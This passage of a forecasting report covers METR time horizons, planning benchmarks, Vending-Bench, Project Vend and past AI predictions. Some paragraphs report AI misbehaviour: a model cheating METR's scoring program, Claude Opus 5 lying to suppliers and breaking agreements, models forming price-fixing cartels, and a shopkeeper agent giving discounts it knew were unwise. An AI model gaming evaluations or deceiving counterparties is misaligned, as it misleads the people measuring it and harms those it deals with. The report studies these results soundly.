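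In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The new estimates left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, but shortened it from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The change of tasks accounts for part of that drop. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper.

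The table lists some estimates on the newer tasks, in order of release.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
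| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher who had predicted slower progress two months earlier. Cotra did not take the figure literally because the model had already solved most of the tasks, so the estimate depended on a few results on the longest ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

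METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026) but gave no robust time horizon for it because of cheating. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a model passes 60% of its runs on 16-hour tasks, but a third of those passes exploit a flaw in the scoring program. With *β* again at 0.6, the horizon is about 26 hours if METR counts every pass and about 10 hours if it counts the cheats as failures. The 10-hour figure may be too low, since the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating.

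METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tests of judgement, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the best time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

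Those two figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of one hour. GPT-6 Astra came out 19 months later, and if its horizon is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, or 5.3 times in all. A comparison of two models measured on different tasks can't establish a trend, but it rules out a large mistake in the reporting.

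### Extending the trend to months

If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every *D* months, it will reach *T* hours after

*D* × log₂(*T*/40) months

A work month (about 167 hours) is 2.06 doublings away, and six work months (1,000 hours) are 4.64 doublings away. The table gives the wait for each at the recent pace and at the pace METR first reported, one doubling every seven months. The rows for 80% success assume that the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, which adds 2.31 doublings.

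| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% success | 7 months | 14 months |
| Work month, 80% success | 16 months | 31 months |
| Six work months, 50% success | 17 months | 33 months |
| Six work months, 80% success | 25 months | 49 months |

METR plots horizons against release dates, so the months are counted from the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the faster pace, a model with a horizon of one work month would come out in the spring of 2027, and one with a horizon of six work months in early 2028. At the slower pace, these models would come out in late 2027 and mid-2029.

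The starting figure is the assumption that matters least. If "about a work week" means 30 or 50 hours, the dates move by a month or two at the faster pace. Even if the figure were wrong by a factor of 2.3, they would move by only 4 months at that pace and 8 at the slower one. The doubling time matters much more, and it may not stay constant. It could lengthen if companies run out of money or useful training tasks, or shorten if AI speeds up AI research.

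The calculation also assumes that month-long tasks follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty as shorter ones. It covers only tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Moss fitted four reasonable models of the trend to METR's data. They matched the data almost equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly, so a good fit to past horizons is weak evidence for any of the dates in the table.

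### Few long tasks, and few people to time them

The latest horizons depend on the longest tasks, and METR has the least data on those. In Time Horizon 1.1, people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so METR used estimates for the other 26. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all 228 tasks had an expert's estimate or a similar substitute.

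Thirty-one tasks would be too few even if their timings were perfect. Suppose a model solves half of them and gets the same result each time it repeats a task. The margin of error from chance alone is then about 18 percentage points either way, and with *β* at 0.6, a success rate of 68% instead of 50% would mean a horizon more than twice as long. Running each task six times does little to reduce this margin. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

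Because so few tasks are informative, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but affected earlier models less.

Human times can be too long or too short. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job, because the people it hires don't know the project. But it also drops failed attempts, which makes the times too short. If three people give up on a task and a fourth finishes it in six hours, METR records six hours, although most people would need more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) measured how much such problems matter. Taking the failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn a horizon of 40 hours into 51 to 59. Including the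 uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same number multiplies all horizons by that number too, so the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend, and ErnestScribbler suggests one that METR's public data can't test. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than they appear to.

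### Whether human time measures difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed all 228 tasks and 26 models in October 2026. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rose fairly steadily outside that range. Progress from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

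Their curve predicted results better than METR's on all 12 of their measures, but most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same answers. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons. The exponential growth, which they do not challenge, is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of how METR fits its curve.

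Their result is more worrying for the extrapolation, because the relationship between task length and difficulty could bend again beyond the range of existing tasks. If difficulty barely rises between one week and one month, horizons will jump with little improvement in the models, but if it rises steeply, horizons will stall while models keep improving at the usual rate. A month-long project might be hard mainly because it contains a lot of code, or because a wrong decision in the first week ruins the next three weeks of work, and these would give very different curves.

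Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor predictor of whether AI systems will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that this time had little relation to models' success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relation across a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between different kinds of work.

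METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR scores each task on 16 kinds of messiness. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average is 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks, and that they did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons were converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. The method is also weakest at the 80% level. Still, company research is much closer than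 METR's tasks to the work people want AI to do.

If internal horizons stayed 33 times shorter, they would lag by five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, but if this continues, progress on tidy tasks will become less useful for forecasting when AI can do messy ones.

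### Telling a fast trend from a slow one

The best horizon would grow from 40 hours to about 127 by March 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and to about 72 if it doubled every 7 months. METR's estimates are too imprecise to reliably tell those two figures apart. On the January 2026 tasks, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. By September 2027 the predictions would be about 400 and 130 hours, which METR could distinguish even with errors of that size, provided that it has enough tasks in that range.

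Timing those tasks would be expensive. Thirty tasks of 167 hours each, with four people attempting each one, would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's working time. Thirty tasks of 1,000 hours would take sixty years. Evaluators could save money by using companies' records of finished projects and giving the agent the code as it stood on the first day. But the recorded hours would come from people who already knew the code, so evaluators would also have to time some newcomers to make the results comparable with earlier results.

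They should also run several older models on the new tasks. In January 2026, the estimated horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. A similar shift could look like a slowdown or a leap in the trend. If the older models' horizons stayed the same, a change in the growth rate would more likely be due to the new models.

Recording intermediate results would also help. Following Zhao's design, evaluators could give an agent a one-week project and a one-month project that begins with the same week of work, and check both after the first week. If the agent did equally well in both, its results on short tasks would be a fair guide to how it starts long ones. Further weekly checks on the longer project would show whether failures became rarer over time, as Ord now believes, or more common as early mistakes accumulated.

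## Can AI systems pursue a goal for months?

People use "planning" loosely to cover at least four abilities, and AI systems are much further along in some than in others. Even a month-long software project with weekly checks would test only part of long-term goal pursuit, because the evaluators choose the goal and the agent never has to wait for anyone.

Suppose a small museum asks an agent to double its visitor numbers within a year. The agent has to make a plan, such as a new exhibition followed by a campaign aimed at schools, and judge whether that plan is worth pursuing. If most people stay away because the museum closes at four, even a superb exhibition won't double the number of visitors. The agent also has to carry out thousands of steps, from booking printers to answering teachers' emails, without a mistake that ruins the rest. And it has to keep working toward the goal for the whole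 year, even though some replies take weeks and the staff keep asking it for other things.

### Making a plan

Research on planning by computer is much older than language models. In its classical form, a problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions, each with conditions that must hold before it and effects that follow from it. If *s* is the set of facts that are true now, an action changes it to

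*s*′ = (*s* \ *D*) ∪ *A*

where *D* contains the facts that the action makes false and *A* those that it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends with the goal being true. A short program can check any plan by applying the formula at each step.

The standard teaching example is Blocksworld. Block A sits on block B, and blocks B and C are on the table. A robot hand can hold one block at a time. To get B onto C, the hand must lift A, put it on the table, lift B and place it on C.

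Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University released PlanBench in 2022 to test language models on planning problems written in English. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. The researchers then disguised the problems by replacing words with unrelated ones, so that lifting a block might become "attack". The logic was identical, so a conventional planning program would have done just as well, but no language model of that period solved even 5% of the disguised problems.

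Kambhampati concluded that language models can't plan by themselves. He argued that they were recalling plans similar to ones in their training text, and that this stopped working when the wording of a problem gave no clue about which plan to recall. He recommended having a model propose plans and a separate program check them.

This was a fair description of the models of 2022 and 2023, but reasoning models soon made it outdated. In September 2024, Kambhampati's own group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem at almost no cost. A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 could compete with LAMA, another strong conventional planner, on a range of standard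 planning problems. Disguising the words still lowered GPT-5's scores, but by less than it had for earlier models.

Kambhampati was at least partly right about what early models lacked. A reasoning model can write a plan, detect that the sixth step requires a block that is still covered, and try again before it answers. This process is closer to the cycle of proposing and checking that he recommended than to the single guess he criticized.

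PlanBench's problems list every action and all its effects, so they don't test the harder part of most real plans, which is finding out what the actions will do. Nobody can give the museum's agent a list of how many visitors each kind of advertisement will bring.

### Carrying out thousands of steps

Even with a good plan, an agent can fail if it loses track of where it is in the plan. In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Beyond a certain number of discs, the models never succeeded, and giving them the correct procedure barely helped. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move in one answer, and that some stopped because the answer would have been too long.

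Akshit Sinha and colleagues isolated the problem better that September. They gave models the plan and all the facts, so the models only had to look up numbers and add them to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on single steps soon made mistakes, and they made more when their own earlier mistakes were in the context window. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering largely did. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

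In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant had a small, cheap model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without one mistake. Each call to the model chose a single move, and the scaffold kept repeating the call until one move was several votes ahead. If each vote is wrong with probability *e*, and all the wrong votes agree, the chance that the wrong move gets three votes ahead first is

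1 / (1 + ((1 − *e*)/*e*)³)

For *e* = 0.2%, that is about eight in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is under 1%. The calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If the model misreads its instructions in the same way every time, all its votes will be for the same wrong move.

Voting also requires a right answer for the votes to agree on. Ten drafts of an email to a headteacher will all be different, and several may be fine. But where each step is clear, the number of steps no longer looks like the main obstacle. In the office tasks of OSWorld 2.0, agents more often failed because they kept following a plan after the facts had changed.

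### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, tests whether an agent can keep pursuing one goal through a very long run. The agent operates a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original results, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its worst run ended below $500. In one failed run, the model assumed an order had arrived before it had, couldn't find the goods and decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to close a business, so the daily fee continued, and the model reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. Such breakdowns didn't tend to happen when the model's context window filled up, so a shortage of memory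 doesn't explain them. The models seem to have misread one event and then treated everything afterwards as confirmation.

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A business that misses its fee for ten days goes bankrupt. Epoch AI notes that each model's headline score is its average over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output, but the context window holds only 69,000 tokens. The agent can therefore see about a thousandth of that output at any moment, and it depends on notes and reminders for the rest.

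Scores have risen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with an average final balance of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) describes a competition in which three models ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

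These results are modest. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy in Vending-Bench 2 could make $206 a day once it was running, or roughly $63,000 over the year. Opus 5 made about $29 a day, but it faced competitors that could undercut its prices, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. An agent can run a business steadily for a year, and the remaining gap comes less from forgetting the goal than from failing to find the most profitable products and suppliers.

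The typical failure has also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Distill Intelligence reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 made less money than expected and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs.

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 stress profit above everything else, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may see no harm in lying to a simulated supplier. Even so, the early models lost track of the goal, while Opus 5 pursued it so persistently that it became dishonest. Steinhardt's optimization anchor suggested this kind of behaviour would emerge, since secret deals and broken promises help with many goals. A real company that acted this way could lose its suppliers or end up in court, and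 a simulation that leaves out those risks will make the strategy look better than it is.

The agent in a simulated year also never has to wait, as it would in a real one, because each day begins as soon as it has finished the last. It gets 3,000 to 6,000 messages for the year, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. Most days are alike, so an agent that can check stock, reorder and adjust prices for one week has most of what it needs for the other 51. The test is therefore closer to a long shift than to a project in which the work in the tenth month is very different from the work in the first.

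### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real customers in Project Vend. For about a month in the spring of 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging program Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes at a loss. It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced the end of the discount, but it was offering it again within days. For a day or so around April 1, it told customers it would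 deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The discounts are the most instructive failure. Claudius could explain why they were a bad idea, but it still granted them to a long series of customers who each made a small, reasonable-sounding request. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too ready to agree. A person running a shop also wants to please customers, but considers whether the shop can still pay its rent.

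In the second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking costs and orders, and a second agent acted as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic thought the shop had benefited greatly from procedures such as making Claudius research the price and delivery time before it promised anything. The chief executive was less useful. It approved lenient treatment of customers far more often than it refused, and the two agents sometimes chatted overnight about eternal transcendence.

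IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so nobody can tell which of them made the shop profitable. If the procedures were mainly responsible, then people had supplied in advance the discipline needed to pursue a goal for months, and an agent in an unfamiliar business would have to develop its own.

The customers also made the shop an odd test. Many of Anthropic's employees enjoyed trying to trick Claudius, which ordinary shoppers wouldn't bother to do. When The Wall Street Journal put a version in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving things away, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000. On the other hand, some people buy from an AI shopkeeper because it is an AI. Novelty probably also attracted some donors to the AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage in which a group of agents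 raised about $2,000 for charity over 30 days in 2025.

Andon Labs has since put two more agents, Luna and Mona, in charge of physical retail businesses. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona generated 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (not profit), closed business deals and hosted events for AI agents. Mona lost money on one event in exchange for publicity. That could be good long-term planning or an excuse for a bad decision, and only sales in the following months could show which.

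### Who directed the largest projects

AI systems have also contributed to projects far more impressive than a shop. In these, people supplied most of the direction.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour would take 1,070 hours, about four times as many as there are in 11 days, so the supervisor must have relied mainly on tests. A port suits this arrangement very well because the old program already shows what the new one should do in every situation. Somebody had also decided beforehand that Bun should move to Rust, a kind of decision that software companies can debate for years.

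GitHub's project was longer, taking about three and a half months to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) reports that one engineer led most of the work with support from a team. It puts the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimates that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

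This can be consistent with a time horizon of about a work week, because a supervisor can divide the job into pieces. A team of five working for 18 months would put in about 15,000 hours, or 1,875 eight-hour days. Suppose the job is divided into 1,875 pieces that would each take a person a day, and agents succeed at 80% of them. If tests catch the failures, the engineer has 375 to sort out, or about five per working day over three and a half months, which one person can manage. Without the engineer, the agents would have to decide for themselves how to divide the work, which failures mattered and when the design needed to change, and a few bad decisions could spoil hundreds of pieces.

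The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, required much more originality. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. Alpöge says he guided the approach until, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

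Alpöge and the model both deserve credit. Alpöge guided the choice of approach to a problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years, and choosing an approach is most of what mathematicians mean by judgement. By the end, though, the model was finding ways forward faster than Alpöge. The division of labour changed even within this one project, and nobody has rerun the work without Alpöge to find out how much the guidance contributed.

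All three projects had a one-sentence goal and a reliable way to tell whether the work had reached it. For the museum, "double the number of visitors" is a clear enough goal, but the agent can't run a test on Tuesday to learn whether Monday's decision was right.

### Judging what is worth pursuing

Poor judgement slows an agent down, and the delay depends on how fast the agent can try things. Suppose a project has ten possible routes, only one of which works, and each takes two weeks to test. Someone who tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, or 11 weeks. Someone who can rule out five of the bad ones by thinking needs three attempts on average, or six weeks. In programming and mathematics, an agent without that judgement can catch up by testing each route in an afternoon, but it can't speed up a test that requires waiting two weeks to see whether customers come back.

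There are few tests of judgement because people usually have to grade the answers. METR's November 2026 update included two. Kinniment and colleagues were studying how far publicly available models could speed up AI research, and much of research consists of deciding what to do next. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. A good evaluation has to measure something important without rewarding tricks, and its designer can't confirm that by running a program.

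Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These statements can both be true if an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful. In that case, the models improved noticeably in a year but had yet to produce a design that METR would use.

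In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Todd's forecast about philosophical arguments relies on a similar test. An agent running a museum needs a similar skill when it chooses between two well-written proposals, because it has to detect which one rests on a bad assumption. Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument good, so when a model's scores differ from the graders', the model may be wrong or its scores may reflect a different school of philosophy.

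METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Two verbal ratings a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

OpenAI published evidence of a similar gap in the same week, from inside its own research teams. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

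The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how agents perform on work that researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is consistent with the September announcement, because a system can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail at half of those that take an afternoon, though an intern with that record would need close supervision.

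Results also varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. The failures count against the view that performance depends only on whether results can be checked, because a program can test whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs. Some work is simply difficult, or requires knowing a company's large and unusual codebase.

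Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify. It also reports that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. The figures in Naam's essay imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on internal tasks of about 12 minutes.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours would take longer for the newcomers whom METR times. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file or a wrong assumption in the request. If 15% are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would lower the 80% figure much more than the 50% one. Naam's essay includes a reply to this objection. However, noticing that a request makes no sense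 and saying so is part of judgement, and an agent that works on such a request for hours has failed in an important way.

AI can still speed up research under human direction. Newsroom America mentions another METR study from November, heavily redacted, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. At OpenAI, researchers often run several agents at once, and Udinmwen reports that some use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on them. People who expect AI research to automate itself can reasonably point to these numbers. But both numbers are about researchers getting much more done with AI, and a company that removed the researchers would also lose the people who decide which of the agents' results to follow up.

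### Six months without directions

Suleyman's challenge, to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 of profit, comes close to testing all four abilities at once, but it would need several changes before its result could persuade a sceptic.

The test should run for six months of real time, and the evaluators should give the agent only the goal. The agent will need people to sign contracts and move boxes, but they should do only what it asks, record every exchange, and avoid giving direction, even by remarking that a product won't sell. The developers should not be allowed to adjust the scaffold during the test, as they did between the phases of Project Vend. A tenfold return is a poor target because it rewards reckless bets. A better one would be a business that makes a profit in its sixth month, after paying for the agent's computing. Some of the agents should pursue goals outside commerce, such as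 the museum's.

To rule out luck, the evaluators should have agents run several such businesses at once. If one in ten would succeed even without competent management, and 12 agents each ran one, five or more would succeed by luck less than half a percent of the time. The businesses should be in different towns and trades, because otherwise a single trend could make them all succeed. For comparison, experienced people should run similar businesses with the same budget. The evaluators should count a run as a failure if the agent cheats its suppliers or breaks its agreements, whatever its final balance.

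During the third month, the evaluators should secretly make each agent's original plan unworkable, for example by having its main supplier withdraw. The agent's records would show how soon it noticed and whether it changed the plan or only replaced the supplier. This would make it easy to recognize an agent that had been following a fixed list of steps.

Half of the agents should start with plans written by the experienced people, and the other half should write their own. If the first group succeeded and the second failed, the agents' weakness would be mainly in judgement, and a company could hire one good manager to set the direction for many of them. If both groups drifted from the goal by the fourth month, the manager would have to keep monitoring the agents.

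## What forecasters predicted, and what they expect now

Testing an AI system on a long project can take six months, and companies and governments have to plan before the results are in. Until then they rely on forecasters, who have been making predictions about tool use, efficient learning and long projects for ten years.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2023

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach a list of milestones. A milestone counted as reached once one of the best-funded laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. In all, 352 researchers took part, but only a few dozen answered each question. The table gives the median date by which they expected a 50% chance of success.

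| Milestone | Even odds by | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize an object in real scenes after one labelled picture | Late 2025 | Probably met on time |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | Early 2023 | Probably missed, but not by much |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after 10 minutes | Late 2028 | Met for simple games |
| Beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have | About 2034 | Still open |
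| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Missed by years |

The milestone on pictures is hard to score. Current models can pick out an unfamiliar gadget in new photographs after being shown a photograph of it, but an evaluator can rarely be sure that the training data contained no pictures of the gadget. Recognizing a new object is also a much smaller feat than learning a subject from a textbook.

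AI narrowly missed the Atari milestone. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero reached about human level on the median game in a standard set of 26, but after two hours of play per game instead of 20 minutes. However, its developers compared it with a practised tester, while the survey asked only about novices. In the survey's harder question, about random games, the system may train on other games first. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models could meet that standard on small puzzle games, but the question also covers difficult games. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by next year. Erdil also expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by then, about five years later than the survey's median forecast.

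Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. The Chinese model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems about 25 years earlier than the median forecast. The best human score was 90.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers and added new questions, some about abilities close to tool mastery. The respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could, without help, build a payment-processing website from scratch or download and fine-tune a language model. Agents that finish day-long software jobs can do both, so these forecasts were too late by at least a year or two.

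### Steinhardt's forecasts

In August 2021 Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored about 50%. Progress was slightly slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate tampering.

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, from June 2023, Steinhardt predicted that the leading language model of 2030 would be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and would work perhaps five times as fast as a person. Copies of the model would also learn in parallel. If a million copies each learned for a day and then combined the changes to their weights, the model would gain more than 2,500 years of experience.

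With four years to go, the prediction about mathematics already looks too cautious, at least for finding proofs. Agents are several times faster than people on many tasks they complete. Parallel learning has progressed much less. The closest example in use is probably Cursor's Tab model, which learns only to predict the next edit. Forgetting and slow learning would both make it hard to merge a day's experience from a million different jobs.

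### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate to 24 because progress might have sped up recently. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40.

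Seven weeks later, she called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, though it might no longer be possible to measure.

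Her January forecast implied about a 1% chance of a 100-hour horizon, assuming the forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Within two months, she had come to expect a horizon that long.

The latest figure, a work week for GPT-6 Astra (released in September), equals her 80th percentile. At the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of December would have a horizon of nearly 80 hours, which had about a 1 in 40 chance in her original forecast. On the same trend, the horizon would reach 100 hours early in 2027, so the March guess may turn out slightly too high, though METR's estimates are too uncertain for anyone to be sure. The January forecast was clearly too low, mostly because it gave too much weight to the slow years before 2024.

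### Which way the errors ran

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on tasks whose results can be checked, but they have sometimes overestimated it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that the longest time horizon of any AI model might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, fell well short.

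The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the scenario *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. The group also forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* changed his median to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

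Too few results exist to show whether forecasts about learning from one exposure and long-term goal pursuit tend to be early or late. The milestones on games and pictures suggest errors of a few years at most. The forecasts closest to the abilities in this report haven't come due, such as Patel's even odds that an AI could do his company's taxes by 2028. Questions about checkable work are easier to resolve, so they make up most of any record of past forecasts. One group's forecast was 25 years too late for the Putnam contest but several years too early for laundry, so the late forecasts on mathematics don't justify bringing every forecast forward.

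### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

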